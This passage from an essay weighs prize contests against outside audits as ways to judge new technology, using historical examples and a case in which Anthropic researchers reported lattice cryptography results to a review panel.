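Entrants carry the financial risk instead, which excludes anyone who can't afford to lose. Jouffroy could not pay for the second run that might have won him the French steamboat monopoly. The organiser also has to define success in advance, and entrants will build to that definition. The desert course had no pedestrians, and fully driverless taxis did not open to the public for another 15 years.

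An outside audit suits a funder who has to judge something that already exists. Auditors need time, expertise and access, and checking can take longer than the original work, as Anthropic's researchers found with AES. Auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit may hesitate to offend it. If auditors promise secrecy, they can't correct rumours, which was a problem during the two weeks when members of the cryptography panel had the lattice results and the public did not.

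Auditors may also see only what the company chooses to show them. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack on several other kinds of lattice system, but it's hard to know how reassuring that is without knowing how hard Anthropic looked. The panel has asked AI labs to report what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each.
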